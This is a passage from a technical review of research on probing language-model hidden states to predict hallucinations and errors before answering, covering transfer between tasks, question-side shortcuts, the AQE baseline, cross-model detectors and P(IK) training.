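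The same arithmetic weakens the evidence for transfer within question answering. The detector's accuracy of 73.32% and F1 of 64.79% imply that always guessing the more common label would have been correct for at least about 70% of the unseen questions. The detector was therefore at most about three points more accurate than that guess.

The results on unseen translation and ANAH are better, because always predicting the same label would have given F1 scores of about 63% and 69%, well below the actual scores. For ANAH, however, Ji and colleagues used the existing annotations as labels and don't describe having Llama 2 answer the questions. If other models wrote the annotated answers, the detector may have recognised questions that are hard for models in general.

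In another experiment, they predicted Llama 2's hallucinations from Mistral 7B's hidden states instead of Llama 2's own. Accuracy fell from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering, and by 1.67 points on dialogue, 3.53 on summarisation and 3.76 on translation. Mistral's states can't show which facts Llama 2 has stored, so most of the detector's accuracy must come from the query itself or from knowledge that the two models share. This result could also support the sceptics' argument about shortcuts. It would explain why a detector is tied to its task, since what makes a translation difficult, such as an uncommon pair of languages, doesn't predict which trivia questions are difficult.

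### Unanswerable and unknown questions

Research on unanswerable questions offers another test of whether one signal serves several purposes. Here, a question is unanswerable if the material supplied with it doesn't contain the answer, and unknown if the model hasn't stored the answer. If someone asks which country Hungerford is in and supplies a passage about German schools, a model that must rely on the passage should decline to answer, even if it has stored the fact that Hungerford is in the United Kingdom. Without the passage, the question has a correct answer that some models have stored and others haven't.

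Whether a passage answers a question depends only on the two texts, so it is the same for every model, and a model can in principle work it out by comparing them. Whether a model knows the answer to a question without a passage depends on the model, and there is no second text to compare. A detector for unanswerable questions could therefore easily be useless for finding questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

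In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to recognise unanswerable questions in three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They used three datasets that pair questions with passages: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They trained each probe on 800 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, which is on the border between question-only and output-based detection. With an ordinary prompt, the probes' F1 scores ranged from 75.5% to 90.4%.

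A probe's F1 fell on datasets it hadn't trained on, but stayed well above a baseline that used the model's initial embeddings. Slobodkin and colleagues took this as evidence of an abstract answerability signal that doesn't depend on the dataset. But the baseline is weak, because initial embeddings contain nothing about how a question relates to its passage. The researchers also built the unanswerable cases for Natural Questions and MuSiQue in much the same way, by choosing paragraphs close in meaning to the question that lacked the answer. This similarity may explain some of the transfer between the two datasets.

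Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested on a wider range of data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They trained on 2,000 SQuAD examples, using Gemma 2's hidden state at the last token, and compared linear probes with single features from sparse autoencoders. Like SQuAD, two of their test sets, IDK and BoolQ, pair passages with questions. A third contains equations in which either every letter has a value or one letter has none. The fourth, the only one that depends on what the model has stored, contains the question "Do you know what their age is?" about either a popular actor or an invented name.

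On SQuAD itself, the linear probes reached about 90% accuracy and the best features about 80%. Transfer from layer 31 was uneven. Both methods did well on equations, and a few features matched the linear probe on IDK, but the features did badly on BoolQ. Some features did well on the actors, but the linear probe did badly. Results from layer 20 were generally worse, and training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse.

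The linear probe's failure on the actors matters most here, because the probe was trained on questions with missing context and tested on questions where the model lacked knowledge. The failure suggests that these two problems have different signals. However, Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with cutoffs learned on the training data, so some of the failure could come from a cutoff that didn't suit the new data. The probe's performance on new datasets also varied strongly with the random sample of training data used, although rewording the prompt made little difference.

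For each dataset, the researchers found a feature that detected answerability with over 80% accuracy. At layer 20, the features that worked for BoolQ, equations and actors differed from those selected by training on SQuAD. This is what we would expect if the signal holds only within one kind of task. It also shows that a transfer test can fail because training selected the wrong feature, even when the model has a useful one.

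### Transfer between tasks that need the same skill

The best evidence that the signal holds only within one kind of task comes from detectors that use the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained logistic-regression probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. They scored the probes by AUROC, which avoids the problem with cutoffs. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets range from trivia and film roles to arithmetic, film reviews and pronoun puzzles, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large".

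The evaluation favoured transfer in two ways. It used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and it reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. A perfectly reversed ranking would therefore count as perfect transfer. Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, but this measure can't fall below 0.5.

The researchers then subtracted the AUROC of a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the tokens that state the answer. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. This left little transfer except between tasks that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film roles formed one group, since all three require recalling facts. The pronoun puzzles and natural language inference formed another, which the researchers describe as common-sense reasoning. Transfer from TriviaQA to arithmetic was not equal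 to transfer from arithmetic to TriviaQA, and the researchers could not explain why.

Subtracting the logit baseline's AUROC from a transferred probe's gives a result that is hard to interpret, because the baseline varies so much between datasets. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the baseline's AUROC is 0.87 on film reviews, 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would look like a failure on the film reviews and a success on Winogrande. A model also computes its logits from its hidden states, so a probe that only matches the logit baseline may still have found a general signal. The comparison does show that a transferred probe often adds little to information available without any training. That is a practical objection to output-based probes, but a question-only detector has no answer logits to use instead.

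Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question. For Mistral 7B Instruct, these reached AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.96 when trained and tested on the same dataset, so some signal was present before the answer on all ten datasets. The base version had almost no signal on Winogrande, with an AUROC of 0.51. The transfer tests used the best-performing position, which for the instruction-tuned Mistral was at or just after the words that state the answer, so they don't show whether the signal at the end of the question is shared across datasets.

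### One step or several

Later work confirms that there are usable signs of failure before the model answers in tasks other than factual recall. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes on the MATH set of mathematics problems, using specialised Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The probes score about 0.84, while a classifier based on word frequencies scores about 0.77 and one based only on question length scores 0.70. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds a similar signal for whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass its tests. Prompt length alone also predicted success above chance on these tasks, so the researchers also trained probes on hidden states from which they had removed the linear effect of length.

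*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines where transfer stops. Its probes distinguish true statements from false ones, so they aren't question-only detectors, but its tasks depart from plain recall in controlled steps. A direction trained on simple facts carried over to other retrieval tasks. It did much worse on tasks that required counting facts, except one that a model can solve much like a retrieval task. In arithmetic, transfer decayed quickly once an expression had more than one operation.

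These results resemble those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose direction, learned from trivia questions, worked on single sums but failed on word problems with several steps. The boundary may therefore lie between answers that a model can produce in one step and answers that take several, rather than between facts and arithmetic. A signal that covered all one-step answers would be broader than one limited to Orgad and colleagues' groups of skills, but not universal. Difficulty is a possible confound, because a model that can hardly do a task may have no reliable sign of success for a probe to detect.

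Transfer can also depend on which dataset a probe is trained on. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trains probes to predict how a model will verify its own answers, which is a different target from correctness. A probe trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. But the probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the one trained on MNLI. Testing transfer in only one direction would therefore have made the signal look either general or task-bound, depending on the direction.

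### Is a factual signal general enough?

Supporters of a general signal can accept most of this and still argue that transfer among factual datasets is enough. A direction learned from trivia works on cities and birth years, and Bhatnagar and colleagues found transfer between trivia and real search queries. Even in Orgad and colleagues' results, three factual datasets fall into one group. The detector's failure on translation may not matter to someone who needs to screen factual questions from unfamiliar sources.

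There is also some evidence of a broader signal in larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth, and a probe trained on all the domains worked well on each. Because that probe had seen examples from every domain, its success shows that one direction can work for all of them, but not that it would work on a new one. A probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, which means that its ranking was reversed, something an accuracy of 37.5% would not show.

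*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), attributes cosine similarities of about 0.1 between probe directions to overfitting, which can make the directions look unrelated despite a shared signal. It claims that directions computed as differences between averages keep only the shared part. Overfitting by trained probes can't fully explain the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, because they computed their directions as differences between averages and most were still nearly at right angles.

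The two views make the same prediction for short factual questions, so testing more factual datasets won't show which is right. Existing comparisons between tasks don't show this clearly either, because tasks that test different skills usually also differ in format. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, where knowledge and reasoning tasks use different prompt templates. It also cautions that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

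A better test would change one thing at a time. "What year was Thabo Mbeki born?" and "What is 1907 plus 35?" both have four-digit answers and could share a prompt template, but one requires recall and the other addition. The Hungerford question could be written as an open question, a yes-or-no question or a sentence to complete, which would change the format but not the fact required. If signals are tied to skills, a probe's AUROC should fall when the skill changes and stay about the same when only the format changes. If the signal is general, AUROC should stay about the same in both cases.

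Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's hidden states so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them, and the model's F1 at recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. Researchers could also erase the trivia signal in this way, then train a new probe on arithmetic or translation. If the new probe did as well as one trained on unaltered states, the tasks would have separate signals. If its AUROC dropped towards 0.5, they would share a signal, even if the original directions looked different.

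## The case that detectors learn the topic and form of the question

The detector in the earlier example recognises only whether a question is about Olympic medals, where the model gets 80% of its answers wrong, or about cities, where it gets 20% wrong. If the two topics have equally many questions, 80% of the wrong answers are about medals and 80% of the right answers are about cities. When one wrong answer and one right answer are drawn at random, the probability that the wrong one is about medals and the right one is about cities is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the detector ranks these pairs correctly. The topics are reversed with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the detector ranks those pairs incorrectly. In the remaining 32% of pairs, both answers are on the same topic, so they tie and count as half correct. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

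Now give the detector some ability to tell which medal questions, and which city questions, the model will get wrong. If it still ranks every medal question above every city question but has an AUROC of w within each topic, its AUROC on the full dataset is

0.64 + 0.32w.

Raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the overall score only from 0.80 to 0.864. The two detectors score similarly on this dataset but would behave very differently on a third topic, such as birth years. The first has learned nothing about birth years. If it gives all of those questions the same score, its AUROC is 0.5, while the second may keep much of its 0.7.

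Sceptics think that many published detectors rely more on the topic and form of the question than their scores suggest. Seo and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They call it "benchmark hacking" when a detector does well by exploiting the questions in a dataset instead of using information about the model.

### How a question can give away its label

One shortcut comes from incomplete reference answers. One question in ParaRel, a question set that earlier researchers made from a collection of facts, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". The grader marks "mathematics" wrong, although it is also correct. Many people have worked in more than one field, so a detector can learn to predict the grader's mistakes by predicting an error whenever a question asks for someone's field. Seo and colleagues expect such a detector's score to fall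 if the reference answers are completed. Mintaka, another question set, avoids much of the problem because its questions include added constraints, such as which director of *Goodfellas* also attended New York University's film school.

Testing on a new dataset won't necessarily expose this fault, because the same grading method can produce the same mistakes there. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a related problem for probes that judge answers a model has already written. Labels from simple grading rules created an apparent signal that remained even after the paper's controls for transfer.

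Detectors can also use the domain of a question as a shortcut. ParaRel has 31 domains, most of which are types of fact, such as a person's field of work. Llama 3 8B's accuracy in these domains tends towards 0 or 1, so a detector can often predict the label from the domain alone. But this is unreliable for individual questions. A model that is weak on history may still answer questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, and a detector that relies on the domain would flag them anyway.

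The third shortcut is the form of the question. On Mintaka, Llama 3 8B gets 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of questions that ask for a number. A detector can use this difference by recognising yes-or-no questions, whatever their topic. Seo and colleagues also list questions whose answers change with time, such as Barack Obama's age, and suspect that there are other shortcuts not yet discovered.

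### Predicting a model's errors from the text alone

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate the shortcuts' combined effect. They use Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, then train a small three-layer network to predict from that vector whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder does not receive Llama's hidden states, and they assume it is too small to store many facts. The network's success should therefore depend on the question and not on the facts Llama has stored. They call the resulting score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.

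They also train a network of the same design on Llama's own hidden states. Subtracting one score from the other is meant to leave the model-side part:

model-side part ≈ AUROC(hidden state) − AUROC(text encoder).

Seo and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets before and after removing some of the shortcuts. They split ParaRel, Mintaka and their own dataset, Explain, so that the training and test questions came from different domains. Explain asks for long answers to prompts such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'". They also removed Mintaka's yes-or-no and numerical questions and HotpotQA's comparison questions, which ask for a yes or no or a choice between two options.

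The first three columns of figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the last gives the difference for the 70B version. The differences are recalculated from the paper's AUROCs because several of its printed differences don't match them.

| Dataset and version | AQE | Hidden-state probe | Difference | Difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 | 0.0390 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 | 0.1537 |
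| Mintaka, original | 0.6667 | 0.7709 | 0.1042 | 0.1068 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.6406 | 0.7570 | 0.1164 | 0.1119 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.6162 | 0.7279 | 0.1117 | 0.1226 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.7014 | 0.8058 | 0.1044 | 0.1063 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.5537 | 0.7317 | 0.1780 | 0.1486 |
| Explain, same domains | 0.6940 | 0.8468 | 0.1528 | 0.1600 |
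| Explain, new domains | 0.6189 | 0.6855 | 0.0666 | 0.0887 |

On the original datasets, the text encoder predicts Llama's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. On ParaRel, its AUROC is within about 0.06 of that of the probe that reads Llama's hidden states. On domains not seen in training, the encoder falls nearly to chance on ParaRel, while the probe falls from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel and from 0.847 to 0.686 on Explain. Much of the probe's apparent ability to detect what Llama remembers therefore depended on training with questions from the same domains.

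Some of the fall could instead come from the change in test questions, since those in the new domains may be harder to rank by risk. A probe trained on the new domains would show how high a score is possible there, but the paper gives no such result. On ParaRel, the encoder's collapse makes the sceptical explanation likely, since the cue the encoder relied on has almost disappeared.

The mistakes in the printed differences affect one of the paper's conclusions. For the original Mintaka, Seo and colleagues give 0.0854 instead of 0.1042, apparently because they subtracted 0.6855, the encoder's accuracy on a different dataset, HaluEval. For the original HotpotQA, they give 0.1221, using HaluEval's AUROC of 0.6837 as the baseline. HotpotQA's own baseline is 0.7014 in their first table of results, so the difference should be 0.1044. They argue that the model-side part is smallest on the original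 datasets and grows once the shortcuts are removed. With the corrected figures, it grows on ParaRel and HotpotQA, barely changes on Mintaka and shrinks by more than half on Explain.

The difference between the probe and the encoder can grow, as it does on ParaRel, without the probe using more model-side information. In the example of medals and cities, an ability worth 0.20 within each topic added only 0.064 to the overall score, because knowing the topic was already enough to order most of the pairs correctly. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the encoder's score and a perfect 1 that the probe closes. On ParaRel, this share is 35% when the domains are the same and 30% when they are new. It is 31% and 29% on Mintaka, and 35% and 40% on HotpotQA. On Explain, it falls much more, from 50% to 17%.

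### A signal with less room for the topic

Seo and colleagues also tested a signal that can carry very little information about the question. They added the instruction "You must answer in only one word" and averaged the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. They asked for one word because longer answers often start by repeating the subject's name or with a word such as "The", and the model can be confident about those without knowing the answer. This method is borderline question-only detection, since it uses token probabilities but doesn't require the model to write anything.

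A hidden state can encode the topic in detail, whereas this method reduces everything to a single number. On ParaRel with familiar domains, it does far worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.692 against 0.888. With new domains it does slightly better than the probe, at 0.731 against 0.703, and combining the two gives the best result there, 0.761. It also beats the probe on Mintaka with new domains, by 0.755 to 0.728.

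These results fit the sceptics' account well, because the signal that can carry the least information about the topic also degrades least when the domain changes. But they don't extend to long answers. On Explain with new domains, the one-word method reaches only 0.623, below the probe's 0.686. The prompts there ask for an explanation, so the probability of a single word may be a poor predictor of whether several sentences will be correct.

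### What the subtraction cannot separate

The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information make separate contributions that add up, but they may overlap. If a question names an obscure poet, the wording may suggest that most models will fail, and Llama's hidden state may also show that Llama has nothing stored about the poet. The subtraction then attributes the prediction to the text encoder, although it could have been based on either kind of information.

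Seo and colleagues describe AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A full Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might join. With question-side information Q, model-side information M and AUROC A, the value for M would be

½[A(Q and M) − A(Q)] + ½[A(M) − 0.5].

The subtraction gives only the first bracket. Suppose Q alone reaches 0.80, M alone reaches 0.75, and together they reach 0.85. M's contribution is 0.05 by subtraction, but its Shapley value is ½(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.15. Nobody can calculate the Shapley value for a real model, because measuring A(M) requires removing all the question-side information from a hidden state, and there is no known way to do that.

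The subtraction can also overstate how much the probe relies on the model's stored knowledge. A large language model may represent a question more finely than a small encoder does, and a probe can use those details even if they have nothing to do with what the model has stored. The results on Explain suggest that this happened, since moving to new domains lowers the encoder's AUROC by 0.075 but the probe's by 0.161. If the probe's original lead had come entirely from Llama's stored knowledge, it is hard to see why so much of it would disappear when the domain changed. Seo and colleagues attribute the weak result to long answers, which involve more than recalling a fact. That may also be true, but it doesn't explain why the lead was so large on familiar domains.

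The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so a difference of 0.10 could be above or below the true model-side part. AQE is more reliable as a warning about a dataset. If a small text encoder scores 0.83 on a dataset, a hidden-state probe's score of 0.89 is weak evidence that the model can anticipate its own errors.

### Obscurity is visible in the question, but it can still help

Some question-side information generalises, although Seo and colleagues treat it as something that doesn't. The Explain prompts differ only in the name, so the encoder's AUROC of 0.694 must come from the name. Part of that may come from recognising whether the name belongs to a book, a politician or a video game. But the encoder still reaches 0.619 on domains it wasn't trained on, where the most plausible remaining cue is how well known the subject is.

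A subject's obscurity is question-side information, because one can judge it without knowing anything about the model. But models tend to do worse on obscure subjects in almost any dataset of factual questions, so a detector that relies on obscurity should keep some of its accuracy on new data, unlike one that has learned that ParaRel's grader mishandles questions about fields of work.

The popularity of a question's subject can by itself predict hallucinations fairly well. In *FacLens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of the question and compared it with a baseline that uses only the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less popular subjects, the baseline's AUROC is between 0.759 and 0.790 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 0.679 for a model with 1.5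 billion. The network's AUROC is between 0.865 and 0.903. For the three larger models, page views alone achieve 71% to 75% of the network's advantage over chance. Page views did much worse in Gottesman and Geva's tests, so how well popularity predicts hallucinations seems to depend on the mix of questions.

Other researchers had found that a model's hidden state for the subject's name can already contain its response. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a version of their network on that hidden state instead of the one at the end of the question. With the middle layer and the name's last token, this version scores 0.799 to 0.880 on PopQA but only 0.600 to 0.635 on Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. The network that reads the whole question also scores only 0.689 to 0.716 on Natural Questions. Natural Questions may give a detector fewer regularities to exploit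 because its questions are more varied than PopQA's, which are built from a limited number of templates. The more varied questions could also be harder to rank.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) kept only the names and nouns from each question and put them into the sentence "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]". They then trained probes on the hidden states for that sentence to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On average over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes kept 54% of their advantage over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and about 74% on HotpotQA. They kept 76% on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a difficult topic. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the probes did no better than chance, since "savings account" doesn't show how many steps a problem takes.

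So a probe can work from surprisingly little of a factual question. This result doesn't show how much of the remaining signal comes from public information, because the probe reads the model's hidden states, which may reflect how familiar the name is to that model as well as how famous it is in general.

### Detectors that work for more than one model

A cue that depends only on the question should help predict the errors of many models. Ji and colleagues found that Mistral's hidden states predicted Llama 2's hallucinations almost as well as Llama 2's own did. Wang and colleagues transferred a whole detector from one model to another.

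They trained their network on the hidden states and errors of one model, then tested whether it could predict a second model's errors from that model's hidden states. It did poorly, as one might expect, because two separately trained models may use different numbers to represent the same thing. They then retrained the network to also make the distributions of the features it computes from the two models' hidden states as similar as possible. This step used questions but no graded answers from the second model. The retrained network predicted the second model's errors well, particularly when the two models were similar in size. A single network trained on data from all four models also did about as well as the four separate networks.

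Wang and colleagues compare this with how people with similar cognitive styles show similar brain activity during the same task. They infer that language models share internal patterns that indicate whether they have the relevant knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the network learned which questions are hard for models of this kind. All its graded answers came from the first model, so its training examples couldn't show which questions only the second model gets wrong. The alignment step might still have let it detect a signal of the second model's familiarity with a question, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

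Agreement between models can produce a high score by itself. Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, and are either both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Someone who knew only which questions the first model got wrong could predict the second model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80.

Ashuach and colleagues found that their three models agreed on about 80% of factual questions. They therefore compared probes trained to predict the same model's errors from either its own hidden states or a different model's. On the full factual test sets, the AUROC gap between a model's own states and the best alternative, averaged over layers, ranged from −0.012 to +0.021. For two of the three models, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage.

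They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states were better than the other model's on all three factual datasets, by 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers and by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, as one would expect if the model gradually retrieves a fact that the other model may not have. On mathematics, a model's own states had no consistent advantage at any layer, so different models' states seem to be about equally informative about the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

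Selecting questions on which the two models disagree makes the model-specific signal easier to see, but it also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model knows the answer is a sign that the target model doesn't. Part of the lead may therefore come from the other model's states being misleading. But even misleading states would show that hidden states contain information about their own model's success, which would contradict the sceptics' strongest claim. The effect is small, however, and every probe in the comparison was trained and tested on the same dataset.

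### Two text-only baselines, two conclusions

Moreno Cencerrado et al. and Seo et al. both compared hidden-state probes with classifiers that read only the text, and they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Moreno Cencerrado et al. concluded that hidden states contain a signal of the model's competence that the question's text lacks, while Seo et al. concluded that shortcuts had inflated the reported results. To make the two studies easier to compare, the table averages Moreno Cencerrado et al.'s AUROCs over their six models. The differences in the last column were calculated before rounding.

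| Test set | Text-only assessor | Trivia direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.807 | 0.776 | −0.032 |
| Birth years | 0.657 | 0.749 | +0.092 |
| Cities | 0.683 | 0.842 | +0.159 |
| Medals | 0.613 | 0.665 | +0.052 |
| Arithmetic | 0.444 | 0.834 | +0.390 |
| GSM8K | 0.575 | 0.557 | −0.018 |

On TriviaQA, the dataset both methods were trained on, the assessor outperforms the trivia direction for five of the six models. On the held-out datasets, the trivia direction does better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. Four of its five losses are on GSM8K, where neither method is much better than chance.

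Seo and colleagues found the same pattern. Text alone predicts hallucinations well on familiar data, but it falls behind the hidden states on most unfamiliar data. The hidden-state probe's lead is also similar in size. It beats the encoder by 0.067 to 0.154 in their tests with new domains, across both sizes of Llama, and by an average of 0.052 to 0.159 on the three held-out factual datasets in the table. The two groups draw compatible conclusions, though Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues emphasise that this lead exists and Seo and colleagues emphasise how much of the original score it leaves unexplained.

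Text-only information also transfers better than you would expect from either group's account. The assessor learned from trivia but still averages 0.683 on cities, where the questions differ only in the name of the place, so it has presumably learned something about how well known a name is. But on arithmetic it scores below 0.5 for five of the six models, so what it learned from trivia tends to rank the sums in the wrong order. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute the assessor's weakness on new data to spurious correlations in the text, which fits the arithmetic results much better than the city results.

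The assessor and the trivia direction also differ in both input and classifier. The assessor's logistic regression can fit the peculiarities of TriviaQA more closely than a difference between two averages can, which could raise its score there and lower it elsewhere. Some of the trivia direction's lead on new data may therefore come from its simpler classifier rather than from the hidden states. Applying the averaging method to the text embeddings would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that test.

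The TriviaQA result also reveals a problem with AQE. For five models, subtracting the assessor's score from the direction's would give a negative model-side part, even though the same direction predicts their errors on cities far better than the assessor can. An amount of information can't be negative, so this shows that the result depends on the choice of text encoder and classifier. Seo and colleagues would probably have found smaller differences with a stronger encoder.

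A lead over a text encoder on new data does not always come from model-side information. The lead is by far the largest on arithmetic, at 0.390, but the general difficulty of the sums could explain it. The assessor could not learn from trivia which sums are hard, while the language model's hidden states may represent difficulty in a similar way for both. The same could be true of the leads on cities and birth years, though probably to a lesser extent. Ashuach and colleagues found only small differences between a model's own states and another model's, which suggests that much of what carries over is information about difficulty that many models share. This information could still help predict that a model will misplace an obscure town, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two similar models.

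## Whether training on several datasets helps on a new one

A detector trained on one dataset may learn cues that hold only there, so researchers have tried training on several at once. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), probes on generated text failed to transfer between tasks. The paper suggests that each probe may have overfitted to its task, in which case training on a mixture of many tasks might isolate a consistent signal of hallucination, or that there may be no consistent signal.

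The arithmetic used earlier for two datasets shows why a mixture might help. Suppose again that training on one dataset finds a direction g + a, where g is a shared signal and a is specific to the dataset and three times as long. Averaging the directions from k datasets leaves g unchanged, but the specific parts partly cancel if they are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the average and g is then

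1/√(1 + 9/k),

which is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.50 for three and 0.91 for 41. More examples from the same dataset wouldn't help in this way, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same a.

A mixture also creates a new shortcut. If the model gets far more wrong in one dataset than in another, a detector can lower its training error by recognising which dataset a question came from. With the averaging probe, one can see exactly how this happens. For each dataset k, let d_k be the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and let m_k be the midpoint between those two averages. Let r_k be the share of all the right answers in the pool that come from dataset k, and f_k its share of all the wrong answers. The pooled direction is

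μ_true − μ_false = Σ (r_k − f_k) m_k + Σ ½(r_k + f_k) d_k.

The second sum is the part we want, a weighted average of the directions within each dataset. The first sum depends only on where the datasets lie relative to one another, and equals 0.6(m_cities − m_medals) in the example of medals (80% wrong) and cities (20% wrong). On a new set of birth-year questions, this part of the direction measures whether a question resembles the cities questions more than the medals questions, which is unrelated to whether the model knows the year.

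Both effects can occur at once, and both raise the AUROC on a test set drawn from the same mixture as the training data. Telling them apart requires leaving a dataset out of training and computing the AUROC on that dataset alone.

### From trivia to four tasks

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on P(IK), their estimate of whether a model knows the answer. They trained the extra output that produces it, called a value head, on TriviaQA. The model first wrote 30 answers to each question, with random sampling switched on. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss for those copies is

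−20 log q − 10 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when the head's estimate q is 20/30. The head therefore learns to predict how often the model will be right, although every label is a plain yes or no. Only its output at the last token of the question counted in training.

Kadavath and colleagues trained all of the model's weights along with the head, so training could change the hidden states to suit the prediction. Their method therefore isn't a probe in the usual sense. They also tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

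They then trained a second version on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. The table gives AUROCs for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers are right.

| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks | Among the four? |
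|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | yes |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | yes |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | yes |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | yes |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | no |

The first column of scores measures transfer for every task except TriviaQA. The high score on arithmetic is consistent with a later finding by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose much simpler detector transferred well from trivia to single sums.

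The scores in the second column are better in every row, but four of the five don't measure transfer, because the head had trained on other examples of the same tasks. The rise on LAMBADA from 0.606 to 0.853 shows that the model can learn to predict its errors there after training on graded examples. Someone with a new dataset and no graded examples wouldn't get that benefit.

GSM8K is the only task left out of both versions, and its AUROC rose by 0.128. This is direct evidence that a question-only detector can gain from varied training data. However, the mixture includes arithmetic and programming, which plausibly require some of the same skills as mathematical word problems, so the gain fits a signal specific to a kind of task about as well as it fits a general one. Comparing two mixtures also can't show which of the three added tasks helped. And few GSM8K problems had more than half of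 their answers right, so the AUROC depends on a small number of questions counted as known.

Kadavath and colleagues' GSM8K scores aren't directly comparable with the near-chance results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model worked solutions as examples and let it write out its reasoning, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues pushed their models to answer at once.

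Training on more tasks did not fix the calibration of the scores. The trivia-only head was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and it gave almost every LAMBADA question a low score. Adding LAMBADA to the training data fixed the low scores there. On GSM8K, however, the head trained on four tasks was overconfident, whereas the trivia-only head had been underconfident. The four-task head ranked the problems better, but a cutoff of 0.5 would still have been unreliable.

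The heads also responded sensibly to kinds of material they hadn't trained on. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8K, P(IK) tended to rise as the prompt included more of a worked solution, and did so more consistently in the four-task version. Solutions that led to a wrong answer partly misled the head, while irrelevant solutions from other problems lowered its score. A detector that used only the question's topic couldn't have responded to these changes in the added material.

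To check whether P(IK) measures more than a question's general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on TriviaQA for two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, then compared P(IK) on the questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. Each head therefore contained some information about its own model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

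### Forty-one datasets, with the answers supplied

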